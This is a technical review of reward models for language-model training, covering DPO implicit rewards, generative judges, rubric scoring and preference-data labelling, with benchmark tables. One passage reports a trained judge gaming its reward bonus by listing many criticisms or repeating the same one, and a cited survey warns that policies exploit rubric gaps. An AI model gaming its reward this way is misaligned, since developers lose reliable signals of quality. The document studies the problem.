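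Nikulkov tested it on seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using the Skywork preference dataset. Accuracy on half-finished responses rose to 57.6% in the weakest result and 88.9% for the largest model, while accuracy on complete responses changed by less than one point. The benefit also depends on the data. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on half-finished responses was about 85% after training on Skywork, but 66% when Nikulkov trained and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

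Token scores can help a developer see why a response did badly. When a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 where 8 belonged, the score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct.

However, each score is a forecast of how the response will end, not a judgement of the text so far. The forecast also depends on which policy will finish the response, so it may become less accurate as the policy changes during training. Even on ordinary test data, the forecasts' errors correlate with the scores, which means the model has not used all the information available to it.

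The method is also much worse at finding mistakes than training on step labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions marked only by whether the final answer was right, and it scored 44.9. When Nikulkov used general preference data instead, the score was 23.7. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 73.5.

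The clearest practical benefit is in PPO, where one frozen model can serve as both the reward model and the value function. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the resulting policy earned similar scores from a separate reward model. Nikulkov also trained a low-rank adapter for the value function, which saved the same amount of memory but no time. In a direct comparison judged by Gemini 3 Pro, the policy trained with the adapter won 33.7% of the time and the ordinary PPO policy won 34.3%.

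### The implicit reward in DPO

A policy trained with DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, can also act as a reward model without a scoring head. The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective of ordinary RLHF. For a reward r, the ideal policy under that objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

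r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*).

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no policy does better than π*.

Every policy that gives each response some probability is therefore ideal for some reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, that reward is

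β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

This is the policy's implicit reward. Nobody could compute Z(x), since it covers every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a pair. It disappears when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. DPO puts the implicit rewards into the usual loss:

loss = −log sigmoid( β · log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

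Suppose β is 0.1 and the log ratios are +5 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one. Training has made the chosen response about 148 times as likely as before and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.7 and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the chosen response is 0.67.

Log ratios of −3 and −10 would give the same margin, even though both responses would be less likely than under the reference model. The loss depends only on the difference, so DPO can fit a preference without making the better response more likely.

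To score a response, the trained policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every token. The implicit reward is the sum of the differences, multiplied by β. This requires two full language models, while a scalar reward model requires only one. But the sum can stop at any token, so it can score unfinished responses without special training. In Nikulkov's experiments, DPO-trained models correctly ordered 74% to 80% of pairs of half-finished responses.

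### Why exact wording matters

A scalar head scores the features of the whole response, while an implicit reward depends on the probability of each exact word. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that implicit rewards therefore generalize worse to new wording.

Their theory starts with a frozen backbone. After one small training step on a preference pair, the scalar head's score for a new response changes in proportion to

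h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected),

where each h is the backbone's list of features for a prompt and response. The new response gains if its features are more like those of the chosen response than the rejected one. The exact words matter only through the features, and a good language model gives similar features to sentences with similar meanings.

An implicit reward, by contrast, can fail to generalize to tokens that don't appear in training. Suppose a model with a frozen backbone is trained on one-word responses to prefer "Yes" to "No". The layer that predicts the next token has a separate row of weights for each token, and this pair changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". If training never includes "Sure" or "Nope", their rows stay the same and their implicit rewards remain equal, however well the model's features capture their meaning. Razin and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy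 on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, while a scalar head can order them correctly if the features are well organized.

With longer responses, training can even move the implicit reward in the wrong direction, lowering it for a paraphrase of the chosen response. Words that could fill the same position share a fixed total probability, so making one more likely can make its synonym less likely.

The proof covers only one-token responses and a frozen backbone, but the experiments trained every weight and used longer text. In a controlled test, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected responses that disagreed, then trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still perfect, but the implicit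 models were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned the original wording too closely.

The next test used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two ordinary training sets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
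| UltraFeedback | Its test responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scalar heads were better when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. The gap between them and the implicit models was largest across the two mathematics datasets, where the implicit models' accuracy fell almost to chance. But after training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better on mathematics and code. Dependence on wording doesn't account for that result, and Razin and colleagues leave it unexplained.

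They also tested another explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so perhaps it has to learn to write good answers before it can recognize them, and writing them is often harder. This isn't mathematically necessary. The policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while making correct answers at most e^(δ/β) times as likely as before. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.7, that is about 1,100 times. If the chance of writing a correct answer was originally one in a trillion, it would still be at most about one in a billion.

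An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. An implicit reward model recognized them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the scalar model's 98.0%, but produced no correct routes itself.

### Scalar and DPO models on the same data

A second comparison, by Nikulkov, includes larger models. Both kinds of reward model started from the same checkpoints and trained on the same Skywork pairs. The table shows their accuracy on new Skywork pairs and their overall scores on RewardBench 2.

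| Base model | Skywork, scalar | Skywork, DPO | RewardBench 2, scalar | RewardBench 2, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 78.2% | 22.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 79.8% | 28.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 83.0% | 47.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 83.4% | 72.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 82.6% | 73.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 84.4% | 67.3 | 52.5 |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the scalar models did better at every size, as Razin and colleagues would predict. On RewardBench 2, which is further from the training data, the DPO models did better when built on the three smaller Qwen models but much worse when built on the larger ones or on Llama. The advantage that Razin and colleagues found for DPO models on unfamiliar subjects may therefore not extend to larger models, since their tests stopped at 8 billion parameters.

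Part of the gap could come from tuning. Nikulkov trained the DPO models with different software and a learning rate twenty times lower, after finding DPO unstable in the software used for the scalar models. A low learning rate is common for DPO, but a search over settings for each type of model would make the comparison fairer.

These results favor a scalar head for developers who need a scorer, especially with a large backbone. They are weaker evidence about DPO as a way to train a policy, which is its main use. A model's ability to score answers can differ greatly from its ability to generate them. In the route-finding experiment, the same model recognized nearly every correct answer but could not write one.

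## Reward models that write a judgement

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasons. Developers hope this makes better use of the language model's knowledge, lets them spend more computation on hard cases, and gives people reasons they can read. But a written judgement can take over 200 times as long as a quick one.

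### From prompt to verdict

The developer starts with a prompt that contains the user's question, one or more responses, and instructions for judging them. For example, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two responses and lists factors such as accuracy, relevance and level of detail. The model may then reason in writing, perhaps by checking a calculation or listing each response's mistakes. It ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as the letter A or B, so that a program can read it.

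Some judges rate one response at a time and others compare two. A comparison lets the judge look for specific differences, such as the line where two solutions to a math problem diverge, but the verdict may depend on which response comes first in the prompt. This can't happen with a scalar model that scores each response separately. A developer can run the judge again with the responses swapped and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes, but that doubles the compute. Wu and colleagues don't report how often swapping the responses changes their model's verdict.

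Rating responses one at a time avoids the order problem but produces more ties. If a judge gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, two decent answers may both get a 7, and training the policy on those ratings then doesn't favor one over the other.

### Turning text into a reward

Policy training needs a number, and developers can get one from a written judgement in several ways:

- **A stated score.** The judge writes "7" and a program reads it. This is simple but coarse.
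- **The probability of the verdict.** The developer looks at how likely the model was to write each possible verdict. If it gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3, with the rest on other words, the reward for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67.
- **Votes over several samples.** The judge writes several judgements of the same responses, and the developer averages the scores or counts the verdicts. If six of eight judgements favor A, its reward is 0.75.

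The probability of a verdict is less informative when the model writes its reasoning first. The reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. The remaining uncertainty is in which reasoning the model happens to write, and the developer can only see that by sampling again.

Voting also reduces ties, because eight ratings from 1 to 10 can add up to 73 different totals. It can improve accuracy too. If each judgement is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Judgements from one model share many of their errors, though, so the real gain is smaller.

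*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) samples its DeepSeek-GRM judge several times and combines the scores by voting. In each sample, the judge writes its own principles for the question, critiques the responses against those principles, and gives scores. The paper reports that taking more samples from its 27-billion-parameter judge could improve results more than switching to a larger model, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters. A second reward model, called a meta RM, improved on plain voting.

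Comparisons need an extra step, because "A is better than B" doesn't give either response a score. GRPO, for example, needs a score for every response in a group. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgements. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a double-elimination tournament, in which a response drops out after two losses. This takes 14 or 15 judgements for eight responses.

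### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good response. Unlike the attributes in the multi-attribute heads described earlier, these criteria can change with every prompt. The rubric for a medical question might include the correct dose, while one for a poem might include the rhyme scheme.

According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the criteria can come from people, another model or the judge itself. The judge can check them one at a time or all together.

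To turn the results into a reward, *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) combines the scores of the criteria that a response satisfies and rescales the total:

reward = (total − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals the rubric allows. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for a correct method and 2 for checking the result, and deducts 1 for an unsupported claim. Totals can range from −1 to 5. A response with a correct method and an unsupported claim, but no check, gets 2 points, so its reward is 3/6, or 0.5. The paper uses this reward for a model's reasoning, alongside a separate reward for a correct final answer.

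The survey warns that policies can exploit missing criteria or mistakes by the judge, so a higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better response.

A rubric written from the question alone may also miss the differences between two particular responses. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists these differences and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric, checks both responses against each criterion, and chooses a winner. It writes all of this as one continuous text.

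### Training a judge

The simplest generative judge is an ordinary chat model with a suitable prompt. Developers can improve on it by imitation or by reinforcement learning, and many use both.

To train a judge by imitation, the developer has a stronger model write example judgements, then fine-tunes the judge on those that reach the right verdict. Chen and colleagues used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. It wasn't given the human preference label, and it wrote the rubric from a list it had already made of the differences between the two responses, without access to the responses themselves. This restriction was meant to stop it from inventing criteria to defend a choice it had already made. The researchers discarded judgements that disagreed with the human label or misquoted a response, then fine-tuned their judges on 50,000 of the rest.

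Reinforcement learning can train the judge without example judgements. The judge writes several judgements of a labelled pair, and training makes those with the correct verdict more likely. Wu and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for text in the wrong format.

*RM-R1* (2025) combines the two methods. Its judges learn to write their own rubrics and explanations, first from high-quality reasoning examples and then through reinforcement learning. They also sort prompts by type of task. The paper describes the examples, the reinforcement learning and the sorting as indispensable.

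Chen and colleagues measured how much each stage helps, using pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset on which human annotators agreed. A judge that was only prompted chose the preferred response 68.2% of the time. Imitation raised this to 74.5%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict raised it to 75.1%. Their full method, which also rewards the judge for giving the right reasons, reached 77.7%.

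### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A wrong method rarely leads to the right answer to a math problem, but a judge choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing. Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts therefore rewards many bad explanations too.

Researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare judges' critiques with critiques written by people. When a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 chose the right response, Gemini rated its critique as flawed 44% of the time. When Gemini itself was the judge and chose the right response, it rated its own critique as flawed 26% of the time. A critique could count as flawed for making a valid point that the person had left out, but Gemini's grades agreed with the researchers' own on 45 of 49 examples.

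Readable reasons are therefore less useful than they seem. They can help a developer find mistakes, but a sensible verdict doesn't show that the reasons given for it are sound.

Wang and colleagues gave their judge a bonus when its main points matched a person's, as long as its verdict was also correct. Only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, so they trained a scalar model to predict the bonus for the others. They kept updating that model because the judge's writing changed during training. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8% for the higher figure, but its seven results average 63.4%.)

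The judge also learned to exploit the bonus. An early version of the bonus rewarded covering as many of the person's points as possible, so the judge produced long lists of criticisms. Under a later version, it repeated the same criticism.

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting how many of the judge's points could count and letting each point match only one item in the reference list. They then set the score for the reasons to 0 if the verdict was wrong. The table shows results for their 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column shows how often the judge reached a correct verdict without the right evidence.

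| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdict, wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewarding only the verdict | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then adding the two rewards | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| Then multiplying the two rewards | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict improved the judge's score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, which has subtler errors and tests whether length or formatting can mislead a judge. This suggests bad reasons can eventually lead to bad verdicts. Without the limit on points, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. The reference evidence came from larger language models, so the last column partly measures how closely the judge's reasons match another model's.

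### The cost of a judgement

Wu and colleagues trained one model to judge in two ways, which allows a direct comparison of how long each takes. In fast mode, the model reads both responses and immediately outputs A or B; in slow mode, it reasons first. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, a fast judgement took 0.117 seconds and a slow one took 27 seconds, about 230 times as long.

Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy for two million episodes. At one comparison per episode, judging alone would take one GPU about 2.7 days in fast mode and 1.7 years in slow mode. Developers can shorten this time by judging many responses at once and using many GPUs, but slow mode would still take far more computation.

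A commercial model can also be expensive. Wang and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro at $15 per million tokens. At that price, a 1,000-token judgement costs 1.5 cents, and two million of them cost $30,000, not counting input tokens.

### When writing improves accuracy

Comparing the two modes also shows how much written reasoning improves accuracy with the same backbone. The table compares them with two other reward models built on Qwen3-8B. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

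| Reward model | How it judges | Preference data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | One-word verdict | 20,000 pairs | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Slow mode | Written reasoning | 20,000 pairs | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| RIGHTDIFF | Written rubric | 55,000 pairs | 86.1 | 76.1 | – |
| Skywork-V2 | Scalar head | About 20 million annotations | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

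Slow mode beat fast mode by an average of 6.6 points. The scalar Skywork-V2 came within a point of slow mode on average, but it used about a thousand times as much preference data. Written reasoning may therefore be most useful to developers who have few labels and can accept slower judgements.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, RIGHTDIFF beat the other models, averaging 81.1 on the first two benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for GPT-4o and 79.1 for ArmoRM, the best scalar model in their table. They claim that it beats all open reward models, but they left out Skywork-V2 and the model from Wu and colleagues, both of which score higher.

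Reasoning helps much more in some subjects than in others. On RM-Bench, slow mode raised accuracy by 13.7 points in mathematics and 10.9 in coding, but by only 1.2 in chat and 1.4 in safety. As with forum data in *WorldPM*, the largest gains came in subjects where a program can often check the answer. Developers have no such check in chat, where the extra 27 seconds made little difference.

More reasoning can help further. Wu and colleagues list JudgeBench results for o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model that was not trained as a reward model. It scored 74.8% at low reasoning effort, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high.

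Older trained judges scored lower in the same comparison. DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, got 72.7 on RM-Bench and 69.0 on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, Wu and colleagues give it 88.5 in one table and 86.0 in another, perhaps because one score was obtained with voting.

### Do generative judges gain more from size?

Wang and colleagues found that scalar models outperformed generative judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that the judges improved much more with size. The table shows average accuracy on their seven benchmarks, with the 7-billion-parameter judge's average corrected as above.

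| Reward model | Type | Backbone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Scalar | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.7% |
| INF-ORM | Scalar | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 71.8% |
| Trained judge | Generative | R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 63.4% |
| Trained judge | Generative | R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 73.0% |
| Untrained judge | Generative | R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 52.1% |
| Untrained judge | Generative | R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 66.7% |

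The comparison controls for neither the backbone nor the training data. Different developers trained the scalar models on different data, using Llama backbones. The generative judges use Qwen backbones, and their training data includes the training sets of two of the seven benchmarks. Without those two benchmarks, the larger judge's lead over INF-ORM falls from 1.1 points to 0.4.

The choice of backbone could explain much of the scalar models' advantage at the smaller size. In a separate experiment with less data, Wang and colleagues trained judges from two models in the same DeepSeek series. The judge based on Llama, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.6%, while the judge based on Qwen, with 7 billion, averaged 55.5%.

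The larger judge was already 14.6 points better than the smaller one before training, and training reduced the gap to 9.5. This shows that a better language model makes a better judge, which is an advantage of the generative approach, but it doesn't show that scalar models benefit less from a better language model.

Nikulkov's results suggest that scalar models can benefit just as much from increased size as models that write a judgement. The scalar models built on Qwen3 gained 26 points on RewardBench 2 between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. On the same benchmark, the trained judges from Wang and colleagues gained 21 points, from 57.6 to 78.7, between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

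Generative judges don't always improve with size either. Wu and colleagues list RM-Bench results for two versions of RM-R1, each with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The version built on ordinary Qwen chat models rose steadily, from 70.2 to 76.1 to 79.1. The version built on DeepSeek's reasoning models rose from 72.4 to 83.9, then fell to 81.5. (Another table in the paper gives 83.9 for the largest model, which appears to be a mistake.)

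GPT-5, with only a prompt, had the highest average in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, at 74.6%. A developer with access to a much stronger model may not need to train a judge, but has to pay for every judgement.

### Reasoning only about uncertain cases

Wu and colleagues combined their two modes so that the model reasons only when its quick verdict is uncertain. They trained fast mode first, with the loss

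loss = −log sigmoid(P(correct) − P(wrong)) − log(P(A) + P(B)),

where P is the probability of a verdict as the first word of the answer. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with probabilities in place of scores. The second penalizes the model for giving probability to words other than A and B.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the same model to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. To judge a pair of responses, A and B, the model first makes a quick choice, and a program checks for two signs of uncertainty: a small gap between the probabilities of A and B, and too much probability on other words. If both are present, the program adds "tie" and the model starts reasoning, without having to read the responses again.

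The combined system averaged 84.3 on the three benchmarks, compared with 84.2 for always reasoning. It cut the average time per judgement from 26.1 seconds to 19.1. The reduction was 44% on RewardBench but less than 10% on JudgeBench, where most pairs were difficult. Nineteen seconds per judgement is still slow for reinforcement learning.

Ablations show that the quick training also improved the written judgements. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model's slow-mode scores fell by 4.3 points on RewardBench, 4.8 on RM-Bench and 1.7 on JudgeBench. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 69.4 to 55.1 on JudgeBench, partly because it often failed to reach a verdict, though it scored half a point higher on RM-Bench. Training the model to reason changed its fast-mode accuracy by less than a point.

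The check on other words may not be worth keeping. When the gap between A and B was the only test, the 8-billion-parameter system scored about 0.2 points lower on average but saved 41% of the tokens instead of 22.5%.

Reasoning also made some verdicts worse. On JudgeBench, slow mode corrected fast mode on 25.7% of pairs but was wrong on another 18.1% that fast mode got right. Wu and colleagues calculate that always picking the better mode would give 90.3% accuracy, and they see this as room for improvement. But the figure is weak evidence of how much a better way of choosing between the modes could achieve, because with only two possible verdicts, one mode must be right whenever they disagree. By the same calculation, two judges that flipped coins would have a ceiling of 75%.

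### Training with explanations, scoring without them

Another way to avoid the extra computation is to use written judgements only during training. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this for image editing, where a reward model has to judge whether an edited image follows the user's instructions and looks realistic.

Their model has one backbone and two heads. A scoring head learns from preferences, while a language head learns to write an explanation of each edit's strengths and faults. Both losses train the backbone:

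loss = (1 − α) · ranking loss + α · language loss,

with α set to 0.7. The idea is that the backbone must represent details such as a misplaced shadow in order to explain them, and the scoring head can then use the same features. When the model scores an edit, it uses only the scoring head, so it writes nothing.

GPT-5 wrote explanations for 200,000 training examples. Yang and colleagues trained the same model with other kinds of text to find out what made the explanations useful. The table shows accuracy on two image benchmarks.

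| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Explanations of the wrong examples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Explanations written without seeing the score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Explanations written to fit the score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Training with explanations attached to the wrong examples gave worse results than training with no text, so the benefit doesn't come simply from continuing to train the model on language. But neutral captions provided about half of the gain on both benchmarks, so much of the benefit may come from learning to describe the images in more detail rather than from learning to judge them. The model was also not simply copying GPT-5's judgement, since GPT-5 scored only 75.5% on EditReward-Bench as a judge.

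The exact balance between the two losses mattered less. Every value of α from 0.3 to 0.9 was better than using no text, and MMRB2 accuracy was highest at 0.9, where the ranking loss had a tenth of the weight. With an older backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method scored 83.7% on EditReward-Bench. EditReward, an existing scalar model built on the same backbone, scored 79.2%.

Yang and colleagues tested only image editing, and judging text may be harder. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge may have to work through a problem before it can tell which answer is right. Training on explanations might teach a backbone what to look for, but the backbone may not be able to work through the problem in a single pass.

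## The preference data and its labels

Comparisons of reward model designs often change the training data as well, and the data can matter more than the design. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a scalar reward model on Llama-3.1-8B with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the team's previous model, which had the same backbone and kind of loss but a much smaller dataset, averaged 69.1. By contrast, when other teams modified the loss of an older Skywork model built on Gemma 2, none of their versions had a higher average than the original.

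Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, using the same recipe. The models' average scores ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. The lowest-scoring model was trained on a dataset about harmlessness alone, which is poor preparation for tests of mathematics and coding, but the other 38 models' scores still differed by up to 14 points. Training on all the datasets together gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset.

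Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their success is weak evidence for any design they have in common.

### Careful labels or better responses?

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B reward models trained on three older datasets score no higher than 60% on RewardBench's hard chat category, where guessing gives 50%. One trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset scores above 80%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group at Nvidia, points out the older datasets' low scores.

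| Training data | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| Open Assistant | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 79.1 |
| HelpSteer | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |

HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs of responses, but labeling them took a lot of work. At least three annotators rated each response, compared with one for HelpSteer. Two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. The researchers kept the three annotators who agreed most, then dropped about a tenth of the samples because their ratings still differed too much. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

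Agreement on helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 initially to 0.79 in the final data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that rise is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree makes the rest look more consistent.

The datasets differ in more than their labels. A single 43-billion-parameter model wrote the responses in HelpSteer, while several models, most of them stronger, wrote those in HelpSteer2. The researchers also seem to have chosen the learning rate using HelpSteer2 and reused it for the other three datasets.

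A later test in *HelpSteer2-Preference* changed only the filtering and kept the same source of prompts and responses. When the researchers put back the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, accuracy on hard chat fell from 85.7% to 84.2%. When they also used every annotation instead of the closest three, it fell to 82.2%. Filtering helps, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the 20-point gap.

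A dataset's rank can also change with the recipe. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites an experiment in which Llama-2-7B-Chat, after training on UltraFeedback, did little better than guessing on hard chat, and attributes the result to noisy labels. But in the comparison of 39 datasets, UltraFeedback averaged 68.8 and HelpSteer2 63.6. HelpSteer2's small size may explain its lower score. Liu and colleagues trained for one pass, and with their development batch size of 256, its roughly 7,000 pairs would allow only 27 weight updates.

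### Ratings or comparisons

Most datasets contain either ratings or pairwise preferences, which makes it hard to compare the two fairly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators provided both for the same responses. They first rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better of the two and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not mark a tie.

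Three to five annotators compared each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average that rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

Every reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The models trained on ratings learned to predict them with squared error. For comparisons, the researchers tried the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and two versions that use the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better):

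margin loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m · log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose annotators called one response much better than another, and the model scores it 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is high because it penalizes the model heavily until the gap is well above 3 points. The scaled loss has no such target and has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

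The table shows overall scores on RewardBench.

| Labels used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Comparisons with scaled loss, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |
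| Helpfulness ratings, then the same ratings converted to comparisons | 92.9 |

(The paper describes the models trained only on comparisons as "from scratch", which here means that they started from the 70-billion-parameter chat model without first learning from ratings.)

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best model trained on ratings and the best one trained on comparisons were only 0.3 points apart on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 questions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, and the researchers also picked the best of several saved checkpoints by its RewardBench score. The paper concludes that label format matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in the labels. However, the ratings cover about 20,000 training responses, while the filtered comparisons cover about 13,500.

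Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best result. The researchers then raised the score to 94.1 by moving the weights about one and a half times as far as training on comparisons had, in the same direction. They tried nearly 30 distances to find this one. The two kinds of label seem to contain different information. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one. Converting ratings into comparisons can't recover those preferences, which may be why the converted labels added nothing.

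The annotators also wrote reasons for their choices, but training on these reasons didn't help. A generative judge trained to write the reasons before its verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better response.

### More pairs or cleaner pairs

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs included text written by language models. The team kept 26 million after two stages of checking.

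The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. People checked a small set of labels, and in each round the team tested its current reward model on that set. For every pair the model got wrong, a program retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs the model got right, it retrieved fewer as the model's confidence rose, with four pairs when the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and one when it gave 0.9. A group of language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt.

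The second stage needed no more human labels. The team trained another reward model only on pairs that people had checked. It then used this model, along with the best reward model from the first stage and the language-model judges, to check the labels on the remaining pairs. The team threw out pairs that failed, but in some experiments it put them back with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped.

The table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage. The last column comes from a test in which a reward model and language models did the filtering, with no human-labeled examples to guide them.

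| Round | Original labels | Filtered with human guidance | Filtered, with wrong labels swapped | Filtered by models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

Adding more data with the original labels hardly helped, and even another 12 million unchecked pairs in the second stage did not improve the starting model. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 pairs with checked labels beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

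More data still helped once the labels were clean. On the six benchmarks that seem to be the basis for the table, the finished Llama model averages about 86, compared with 79.0 for filtered data at the end of the first stage. The first million pairs raised the score by about 8 points, and the next 25 million by roughly 7. The comparison is rough because the table's figures come from an earlier version of the dataset.

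### Human labels and model labels

In a separate test of a single round, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by just 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. That doesn't mean that people are always better labelers. The benefit depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with:

- When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points to the starting model's score.
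- With notes from a language model on the type of task and what a good response needed, the gain was 1.1 points.
- With search engines and advanced language models as well, it was 3.2 points.

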